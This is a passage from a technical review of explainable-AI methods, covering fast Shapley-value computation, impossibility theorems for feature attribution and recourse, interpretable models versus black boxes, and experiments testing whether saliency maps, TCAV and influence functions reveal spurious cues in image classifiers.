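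For *T* trees with up to *L* leaves, *M* inputs and a maximum depth of *D*, the running time falls from the order of *TL*2ᴹ to *TLD*². With 100 inputs and a depth of 10, a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, becomes a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. By 2020, graphics processors (GPUs) had made the method fast enough for whole customer databases. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) processed 1.2 million rows per second on eight GPUs.

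Recent methods avoid the subsets altogether by replacing the sum with an integral. Mohammadi and colleagues show how this works for a model that multiplies together a factor *u*ⱼ for each input present. Choose a number *t* between 0 and 1, and include each input other than *i* with probability *t*. On average, input *j* then contributes a factor of 1 − *t* + *tu*ⱼ, and averaging over all values of *t* gives the Shapley value:

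$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}(1-t+t\,u_j)\,dt$$

If two inputs have factors 2 and 3, the first input raises the output from 1 to 2 when it comes first and from 3 to 6 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of those increases, 1 and 3, which is 2. The formula gives the integral of 1 + 2*t* from 0 to 1, which is also 2. The software only has to evaluate the product at a few values of *t* and take a weighted average.

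Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts the survival of brain-tumour patients from 396,065 measurements each. The exact calculation took 311 seconds per patient on a GPU. Allowing an error of one millionth cut this to 0.36 seconds, and the largest discrepancy among the five patients was under 0.0000002. The method works for trees and some kinds of regression but not for neural networks in general.

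Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use the same kind of integral for tree ensembles and find that eight values of *t* are enough to reach the limit of ordinary computer precision. They timed explanations of 1,000 rows on a conventional processor:

| Model | Trees | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data, small | 10 | 0.004 s | 0.002 s |
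| Income from census data, large | 1,000 | 7.8 s | 1.3 s |
| House prices, large | 1,000 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s |
| Type of clothing from small images, large | 10,000 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s |

Each run covers 1,000 rows, so its total time in seconds equals the average time per row in milliseconds. Even TreeSHAP on its slowest model here takes about 50 milliseconds per row, so an applicant would not notice the delay.

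These algorithms are exact only in that they correctly compute attributions under a particular definition. When an input is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches of the tree, weighted by how many training examples went each way. The result then depends on the tree's structure, and Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that two equivalent trees can get different explanations. Mathematicians have also proved that attributions can mislead in more basic ways.

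Still, slow computation has not been a good reason for lenders with tree ensembles to withhold explanations since 2018, by which time Lundberg and colleagues had added TreeSHAP to XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for building these models. Organization A, the credit-risk company, worked mainly with tables but did not show its Shapley values to applicants. For tabular data, lenders still need to decide what an applicant needs to know and which changes are feasible, and to check that the explanation is true, and faster software does not help much with these tasks.

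### Images: fast to produce, hard to use

Ordinary heatmaps are quick to compute, so speed was never their main obstacle. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a class activation map, a common type of heatmap, takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas exact Shapley values for *n* inputs take on the order of 2ⁿ forward passes.

Researchers who want Shapley values for images can train a second network to produce them. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced this approach for tables and images and reported speed-ups of several orders of magnitude. During training, the second network proposes a score φᵢ(*x*) for every input, and the training procedure minimises the average of

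$$\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

over many cases *x* and random subsets *S*, where *v*(*S*) is how much the original model's output changes when it receives the inputs in *S* instead of none. The scores for each subset should, in other words, add up to the effect of that subset. After training, the second network produces all the scores in a single pass. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, note that such explainers could handle only inputs of a fixed format, and they extend the approach to irregular grids of sensors.

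*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent timings, for explaining a model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images. KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples took 23.37 seconds per answer, while the paper's one-pass explainer took 0.13 seconds, which is fast enough for a live product. But much of the computation has moved to training the explainer, which required running the original model on 512 subsets for each of more than 9,000 training cases. That is at least 4.6 million runs, as many as KernelSHAP would need for about 3,000 explanations. The training is worthwhile for a service with many users, but a company would probably have to repeat it whenever it changed the model.

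The 0.99 correlation between the fast and slow scores was for a summary of how far the answer relied on the question's wording instead of the image, so the scores for individual regions could still be wrong. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also shrank the images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, grouped the pixels into roughly 16 blocks and tested only two-way answers such as yes or no. A doctor who wanted to know which spot on a scan had led to a diagnosis would need much finer detail. The one-pass version in *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining models of data that changes over time, also gives up some faithfulness for speed.

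The summary score may be more useful to people than the heatmap, because a product could use it to warn them about doubtful answers. Across nine models, on images that contradict common sense, such as a banana that isn't yellow, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 83.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of more ordinary questions, the figure was only about 63 or 64 percent.

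### Large models: slow searches and doubtful results

When a language model writes a long answer, each word of the answer needs its own set of scores, one for each word of the prompt. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues calculate that scoring every word would add only a few percent to the computing time per subset, though they have not tested this. But a 300-word answer to a 500-word prompt would come with about 150,000 scores, and no user would read them. A chatbot can instead describe its reasoning in a short paragraph, but a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

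Users might find it more helpful to see which documents an answer came from. Influence functions could in principle identify these documents, and researchers have made them much more efficient. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients, cutting storage and query time by up to 20 times compared with an earlier method, with equal or better accuracy. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, but with at most 3.8 million training examples, far fewer than a large language model sees in training. They also note that, in this family of methods, longer compressed gradients give better results, but the memory for the approximate *H* grows with the square of their length. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), a leading way to approximate *H* requires so much computation up front that it is worthwhile only for someone who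 wants many scores.

Tracing a model's output to its training data is still too slow for a conversation. In *STRIDE* (2026), a new method took 9.9 hours to trace 500 test queries for a model with 1.38 billion parameters, an average of more than a minute per query. In the same test, the researchers compared each method's scores with the results of training models on different subsets of the data. The scores from two simpler methods barely matched those results, with correlations below 0.1. One of these methods, which just matches words, took about 8 hours, and the other took about 24.

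Sindlinger and colleagues tested quality more directly. They trained one small language model with sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, and another without them. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. At best, 35 percent of the top ten results mentioned both parts in one collection of texts and 26 percent in another. The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86 percent of the top ten results were correct for one pattern, but for a different pattern, all of the top ten results from a plain keyword search were correct.

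Not every result that lowered the figures for facts was an error. Most of these results mentioned either the country or the city, and a model may learn part of a fact from such sentences. But a user who wants a source for the claim that Paris is the capital of France will not be satisfied with a sentence that only mentions Paris.

Testing whether the listed documents mattered means retraining the model without them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a grammar study, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for this check, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. No company could do that for each question, so users would have to trust the list without the check.

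## Mathematical results: what explanation methods cannot guarantee

A lender that uses tree ensembles can compute exact Shapley values in milliseconds, but these may not answer an applicant's question. A positive value for income does not imply that a higher income would help, though an applicant will probably read it that way. Since 2022, researchers have proved several theorems about what explanations cannot guarantee. How much these theorems matter in practice depends mostly on their assumptions about the model, the method and the question.

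### Why a positive score does not mean that more is better

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over a baseline, which may be one reference case or the whole training set. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

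Two models, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*², each have a single input *x* and a baseline of 0.

| *x* | *f*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

At *x* = 1, both models' outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, so any complete method must give *x* a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*. The score correctly measures the difference from the baseline, but it doesn't show whether increasing *x* would raise or lower the output.

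A score of zero can also be misleading. At *x* = 1.5 the second model's score is 0 because its output is back to 0, even though the output is falling steeply there. Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example from cancer trial research, in which a team concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival results. The team may have been right, but they could not establish this from the scores alone.

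With many inputs, completeness fixes only the total, and linearity is what pins down the individual scores. If the model is a sum of functions *f*ⱼ, one per input, the two properties together force the score of input *j* to be

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

where the second term is the function's average over the baseline. Nothing in this formula depends on the slope at *x*ⱼ. Someone could therefore choose any behaviour they like near the case and then bend the function elsewhere to produce any score they like. Suppose we leave *f* alone near *x* = 1 but make it output 3 at the baseline. The score drops from 1 to −2, and a small rise in *x* still raises the output.

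The proof uses this construction and needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in the chosen way near the case and follow straight lines elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks do. Tree ensembles produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but the same construction works with steps.

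Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. The user has one worst-case chance of being right across models where it rises, and another across models where it falls. The theorem shows that these two chances can't add up to more than 1, the total achieved by tossing a coin. It covers any question about how changing an input affects the output near the case being explained, including recourse (whether to raise or lower an input) and spurious features (whether the model reacts at all to the watermark on an X-ray). It does not cover plain gradients, which reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. Most attribution methods also give correct answers for linear models.

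Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the worst case, which matters because training may rarely produce the model on which the user does worst. They proved that, in very simple models of the form *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn at random, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with the networks' actual behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test.

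Simpler methods, including LIME and gradients, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but not reliably. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing, but the inputs were single pixels, and hardly anyone needs to know the effect of changing one pixel. The tabular results are more worrying because one of those datasets was about credit approval.

### Asking the model directly

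Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on changed inputs. One run at *x* = 1.1 is enough to tell *f* from *g*. To find out whether a model reacts to an input at all, their test tries *n* random changes and looks for a large enough effect. It never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

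Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the input may move, and *L* is a limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give about 92 percent.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that passing 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs. At a millisecond per run, that is 20 seconds, which is fine for an audit but slow for a website. The guarantee also requires knowing *L*, which is hard to establish for a large network.

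Most applicants have narrower questions. If someone wants to know what would happen with £5,000 more income, the bank can change that one number and run the model again. The answer is exactly right for that model, but the bank may be using a different one by the time the applicant's income rises.

### Useful advice can't always be consistent

A bank can also use counterfactual methods, which search for changes that would win approval. Ideally, people with nearly identical data would get nearly identical advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no method returning a single set of scores can always both find such changes and keep the advice this consistent.

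An explanation method is recourse sensitive if it points a person towards a change within their reach that would get them a good enough result, whenever such a change exists. It is robust if a small change in the person's data never causes an abrupt change in the explanation.

One of their examples came from an author's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. A checker might accept a photo only if the background is at least 20 points lighter or darker than the person, and a user might be able to change the background's brightness by up to 30 points. If the background is 15 points lighter than the person, the user should lighten it further, since darkening it by 30 would leave it only 15 points darker. If it is 15 points darker, the user should darken it. When the difference is under 10 points, either change will work. A score for background brightness must therefore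 be positive when the user should lighten the background and negative when the user should darken it. If the score changes smoothly in between, it must pass through zero, and a user at that point gets no advice even though either change would work.

When Fokkema and colleagues ran a similar checker on a photo with almost no contrast, LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods all produced flat maps. Following these maps would not have changed the checker's output.

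The theorem's assumptions are mild. The benefit to the user must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. The user can move only a limited distance, and some users must have room to improve. The possible inputs must also include a line along which the user can move, and this line must be longer than the user's reach. Under these conditions, there is some continuous model for which no single explanation meets both requirements. The problem affects LIME and counterfactuals as well as SHAP, so the theorem covers more methods than Bilodeau and colleagues' does. But it applies only near the points where the best direction switches, whereas their theorem applies to any case.

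Counterfactuals always meet the first requirement, giving people advice they can act on, so they must sometimes fail the second, giving similar people similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues think the first matters more, which seems right. Two similar applicants who get different advice may feel unfairly treated, but each can still act on it. The more serious risk is that someone starts paying off a credit card as advised, asks again a month later, and is told to do something else.

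The simplest way to avoid these jumps is to return several options, because the full list of workable changes can shift gradually even when the single best one jumps. Another is to describe the change in different terms, such as "increase the contrast", which is good advice on both sides of zero. Developers can also restrict the model so that any case on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved. Each applicant then has only one nearest approved case, and it moves smoothly as their data changes. Linear models meet this condition, but adding a single squared term can break it.

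### Correlated inputs and retrained models

The theorems so far concern a fixed model, but lenders retrain theirs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ask whether any ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when some inputs are correlated. A faithful ranking matches the order of the model's own scores, and a stable one is the same for every model that training might produce. Complete here means only that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order.

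The main assumption is that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The proof takes four lines. Suppose the inputs are income and debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must place one above the other, for instance income above the debt ratio, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model relies more on the debt ratio, and the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

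The proof applies only if its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it does when the correlated inputs are interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike. Retraining is then as likely as not to swap their ranks. Real inputs are rarely interchangeable. For example, if the debt ratio predicts default much better than income does, most models will rank it first. Caraker and colleagues still found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, so the problem is common even when inputs are not fully interchangeable.

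The work includes 305 theorems and lemmas, derived from 16 axioms and checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The central theorem needs none of the axioms, only the assumption about retraining. Translating the work into Lean exposed two inconsistencies in the original axioms. But Lean cannot check whether axioms describe real training, and some of these are rough. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the axioms imply that boosted trees will use the favoured input 5.26 times as often as the other. Caraker and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

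SHAP's scores can be correct for each model while the models differ. An applicant may get an accurate explanation of why this month's model refused the loan, but the main factor may be different under next month's model, even if the applicant's finances haven't changed. The factor singled out in the first explanation was then partly an accident of training.

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train many models with different random seeds and average the sizes of their SHAP scores. With 25 or more models, they report, fewer than 1 percent of comparisons flip, and interchangeable inputs tie. The averages are useful to an auditor who wants to know which inputs matter to this kind of model in general. They are less useful to an applicant, because the deployed model may rely almost entirely on the debt ratio, and a tie between income and debt ratio would then be bad guidance on which to improve.

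### Interpretable models and their accuracy

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. This solves the problem with *f* and *g*, because anyone can look at the curves and see which one is falling at *x* = 1. It helps less with the other two problems. The photo checker's rule is already simple enough to state in a sentence, yet its advice still switches direction. Lasso, a standard way to build short linear formulas, keeps one input from each correlated group and drops the rest, and Caraker and colleagues point out that it could have kept any of the others instead.

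People can also object to the rules in a readable model. The first rule in Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS predicts rearrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record. A defence lawyer can see that at once and argue that it is unfair. Readability can improve accuracy too. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. Different algorithms performed within 1 percent of one another on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

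Rudin's position is weaker if interpretable models are much less accurate than complex ones, but older evidence suggests they aren't. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a comparison from more than 15 years earlier in which simple models often achieved over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. More recent work focuses on additive models, which learn one curve per input and add up the results, so a person can plot each curve. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new generation of these models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) consider the results of that evaluation strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

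Large benchmarks are less favourable to additive models. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. After tuning, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a leading additive model, scored 1236, and the tree ensemble LightGBM scored 1450. That gap implies that LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 77 percent of datasets. The difference in error is smaller than this win rate might suggest. On average, the best method for each dataset had 15 percent less error than the EBM and 9 percent less than LightGBM.

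The gap in accuracy has since widened with tabular foundation models, which are large networks that developers train in advance and then apply to new tables. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Two percentage points would mean 2,000 more correct predictions for every 100,000 loan applications. The TabArena leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) covers 51 datasets and 99 methods, and one tabular foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6 percent of its comparisons there. So it is no longer safe to assume, as Rudin could in 2018, that the choice of method hardly matters for tables of meaningful features.

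An average over many datasets doesn't settle the matter for a particular lender, though, because the cost varies so much. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested EBMs with and without interactions, which are terms that depend on two inputs at once:

| Dataset | Measure | One input per curve | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | Error (lower is better) | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| California house prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.550 | 0.462 |
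| Diabetes | AUC (higher is better) | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| Adult | AUC (higher is better) | 0.928 | 0.929 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On the last two datasets, the simpler model performs almost as well. On bike rentals, its error is twice as large, probably because the effect of one input depends heavily on another. For example, the effect of the hour of the day presumably differs between workdays and weekends.

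Interactions make the model harder to read because each one is a surface rather than a curve. Koike argues that even the ordinary curves and surfaces are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what experts know. Koike's own model allows only smooth shapes, each a single hill or valley, and used 15 of them in the main test. Its error on bike rentals was 66.0, much lower than that of the model with only one-input curves but clearly higher than that of the full model with interactions. A model can therefore belong to an interpretable family without being easy to interpret, and experiments are needed to find out whether people understand such models.

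Good interpretable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list is a hard search problem, though Rudin reports solving it for the rearrest data in under a minute. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas usually performed best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which would perform best, so a lender would have to try several. Companies also have less commercial incentive to build simple models, since they can't easily charge for each prediction from a three-rule model that anyone could copy.

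Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker version looks better suited to the current evidence, because it would show whether a lender is giving up readability for a large gain in accuracy, as with the bike rentals, or almost none, as with the diabetes data.

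### Verification instead of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers, recommends abandoning post hoc explanation as a way to earn users' trust. It argues that explanations faithful to a large network are too complicated for users to follow, and that simplifying them enough to follow leaves out or distorts what the network does. Instead, the paper proposes that experts in each field test systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the ones that perform well. It offers acetaminophen (paracetamol) as an analogy, which doctors have prescribed for decades because trials showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how.

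Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. It is about post hoc explanations of complex models for users, including both members of the public and experts such as doctors. They exclude interpretable models, accept that XAI tools help with debugging, and support further research into how networks work internally.

The dilemma applies to anyone who wants a short summary of everything a network computed. It is less of a problem for a counterfactual explanation, which omits nearly all of the computation without distorting any of it.

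Verification also can't do everything that people want from explanations. A certificate would show that a lending model is usually right, just as a drug trial shows that a treatment works for most patients, but a refused applicant wants to know whether the model was right in their case and what to do next. Testing is harder for loans than for drugs because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Tests can also miss faults that explanations help to find, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers.

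Some philosophers and clinicians' advocates defend post hoc methods on similarly modest grounds. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that these methods only approximate a system's reasoning and cannot solve the black box problem, but argues that they can still mitigate it and that critics are wrong to dismiss them for not solving it completely.

The theorems are compatible with that defence as long as people treat an explanation as a lead to check. An engineer whose model has thousands of inputs can't test every combination, but can use SHAP to pick out a few suspicious inputs and then change them to see what the model does. If the SHAP scores are misleading, the engineer wastes some time or misses a fault that other tests may catch. A doctor with a patient waiting, or an applicant who sees only the scores, usually can't test the model this way.

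## Tests on models whose faults are known

If an explanation is a lead to check, its value depends on how often it points to a real fault. This is hard to measure on an ordinary model because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a network that recognises birds may rely partly on the background. If a heatmap highlights the sky, the heatmap could be wrong, or it could be correctly showing that the network relies on the sky when it shouldn't.

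Researchers can test explanations by building cases in which they already know the answer. They can erase what a network has learned and see whether its explanations change, train a network to depend on a cue they choose, or use a formula to generate the data or define the model.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that reflects learning should change when the weights are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs, block by block from the output end, until nothing learned remained. At each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. In a second test they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but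 does no better than chance on new ones, so its heatmaps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, a coarser heatmap computed from one of the network's last layers, changed a great deal in both tests and so passed. Guided BackProp, which computes the gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers soon scrambled which pixels counted for or against the output, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible, so someone judging by eye could have taken the map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures closely resembled the maps from the methods that failed.

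In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result depends on the images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, even though the trained one is right to do so. They made pictures combining digits with shapes, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In their examples, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object for each network, and both maps differed from the random network's. This shows that the method can depend on what a network has learned, but a few example maps can't show how reliably it does.

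The scoring has problems too, because the test rewards any change in a map, including change caused by noise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that uninformative random maps get close to the best possible score, which favours gradients because their maps are noisy. They also note that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should ignore the lake both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When they blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did better than gradients. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, which scores poorly on the randomisation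 test, but that doesn't affect their argument about noise.

The randomisation test therefore can't rank methods. If a map barely changes when every weight is randomised, that is still a reason to doubt the method, at least for that kind of image, but passing the test shows very little.

### Planting a fault in an X-ray model

Engineers need more from an explanation than sensitivity to the weights. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

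To test whether explanations help reveal a model's faults, researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, so that the network would learn to rely on this cue. They then confirmed the fault by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. This moved more than 85 percent of the images to the cue's class in a faulty network, compared with less than 10 percent in a sound one.

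They tested four attribution methods on images with the tag and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. On their similarity scale, two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 counts as high.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
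| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient's heatmap was closer to the tag-only map in the sound network than in the faulty one. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not tell from the map alone whether the network was faulty. Guided BackProp, which had failed the 2018 test, was the best of the four methods at highlighting the tag in faulty networks, but it was also the most prone to false alarms.

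The blurred background was much harder to detect. On hand X-rays, the faulty networks' scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. An appendix table gives far higher figures, 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at X-rays without one, where no heatmap can highlight it. On such images, Guided BackProp produced very similar maps for the faulty and sound hand X-ray networks, with a similarity score of 0.75. The other methods' maps were less alike, scoring 0.35 to 0.39, but an engineer with only one network has no sound version to compare it with.

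The second kind of explanation Adebayo and colleagues tested was concept-based. They used TCAV, in which an engineer collects example images of a concept, such as hospital tags. The software finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these from other images, and measures how much a shift in that direction would raise the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It did not detect the blur reliably. If nobody thought to test for tags, the scores for other concepts, such as the wrist bones, did not reveal the problem.

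The third kind ranked training examples with influence functions. For a test image that contained the cue, the top-ranked training images for a faulty network included more images with the same cue. This worked for all three cues, even the blur, but only if the engineer chose a test image with the cue and noticed what the results shared. More of the top-ranked images also came from the correct class, which an engineer might easily take as a sign that the network was working properly.

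### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

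| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, and that with a warning only TCAV led them to reject the faulty network. That is fair if success means rejection. But participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning, while those who saw no explanations never rated it lower. SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have raised some doubt, though perhaps not enough to stop a hospital from using a bad model. Influence functions did not help people tell the networks apart, whether or not they had been warned.

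### A watermark that stands out in any network

In one of the field's best-known successes, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used LRP on a network that told horses from cars, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark. They then found that the watermark was much more common in one class than in the other. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the heatmap had shown what the network learned.

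Researchers put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and trained three groups of networks. For the first group, 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. For the second group, half of each had it, so it was useless. The third group was trained on images without it. The first group learned the shortcut, and its networks scored a random dog above a random cat 92 percent of the time on images watermarked in similar proportions, but only 79 percent of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

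Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the 2019 settings. In all three groups, when a test image had the watermark, its pixels received about twice the average importance. Across the methods, whether the image had the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained only 2 or 3 percent. The results also depended on how the software coded brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Integrated Gradients and two other methods now mostly gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

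A map that highlights a useless watermark may still be right about the network. When the watermark appeared, the accuracy of networks that had never seen it fell from 90 percent to between 85 and 87, so it was affecting their outputs. But the engineer wants to know whether the network has learned a shortcut, and on this evidence the maps can barely show that. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to count the watermarks in the data to confirm their discovery, because the heatmap could have looked much the same if the watermark had been harmless.

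### Inputs that only cancel noise

A good model may even need an input that carries no information about the answer, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure changes with age, so a model can use age to correct the reading.

Suppose the disease puts a patient's blood pressure 1 unit above normal for their age, and healthy patients' blood pressure is 1 unit below normal. Being older adds 3 units and being younger subtracts 3.

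| Patient | Has the disease | Effect of age | Blood pressure | Pressure minus effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, older | Yes | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| B, older | No | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| C, younger | Yes | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| D, younger | No | −3 | −4 | −1 |

Age alone doesn't predict the disease, since half of each age group has it. Blood pressure alone gets patients B and C wrong if the cut-off is zero. Subtracting the effect of age from blood pressure gives the right answer every time, so the best model gives pressure a weight of 1 and age a weight of −1.

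For patient C, the usual SHAP calculation, which treats inputs as independent, gives blood pressure a score of −2 and age a score of +3. A doctor would probably conclude that C's youth was the main sign of disease and that the blood pressure was reassuring. Both conclusions are false. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analysed a noisier version of this problem mathematically in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) and found that most of the common methods they studied give importance to the suppressor. Many popular methods also performed poorly on data of this kind in the experiments reported in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

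The scores correctly show that the model uses age, which is useful to an engineer deciding which inputs the software needs. Haufe and colleagues argue that people usually have other questions, for example whether the model has picked up a real sign of disease or treats a group unfairly. A hiring model might give weight to sex because it discriminates, or because it is removing a sex-related distortion from another input, and the attribution looks the same in both cases. The common check of deleting an input to see whether accuracy falls doesn't help either, because deleting age makes the model wrong about B and C.

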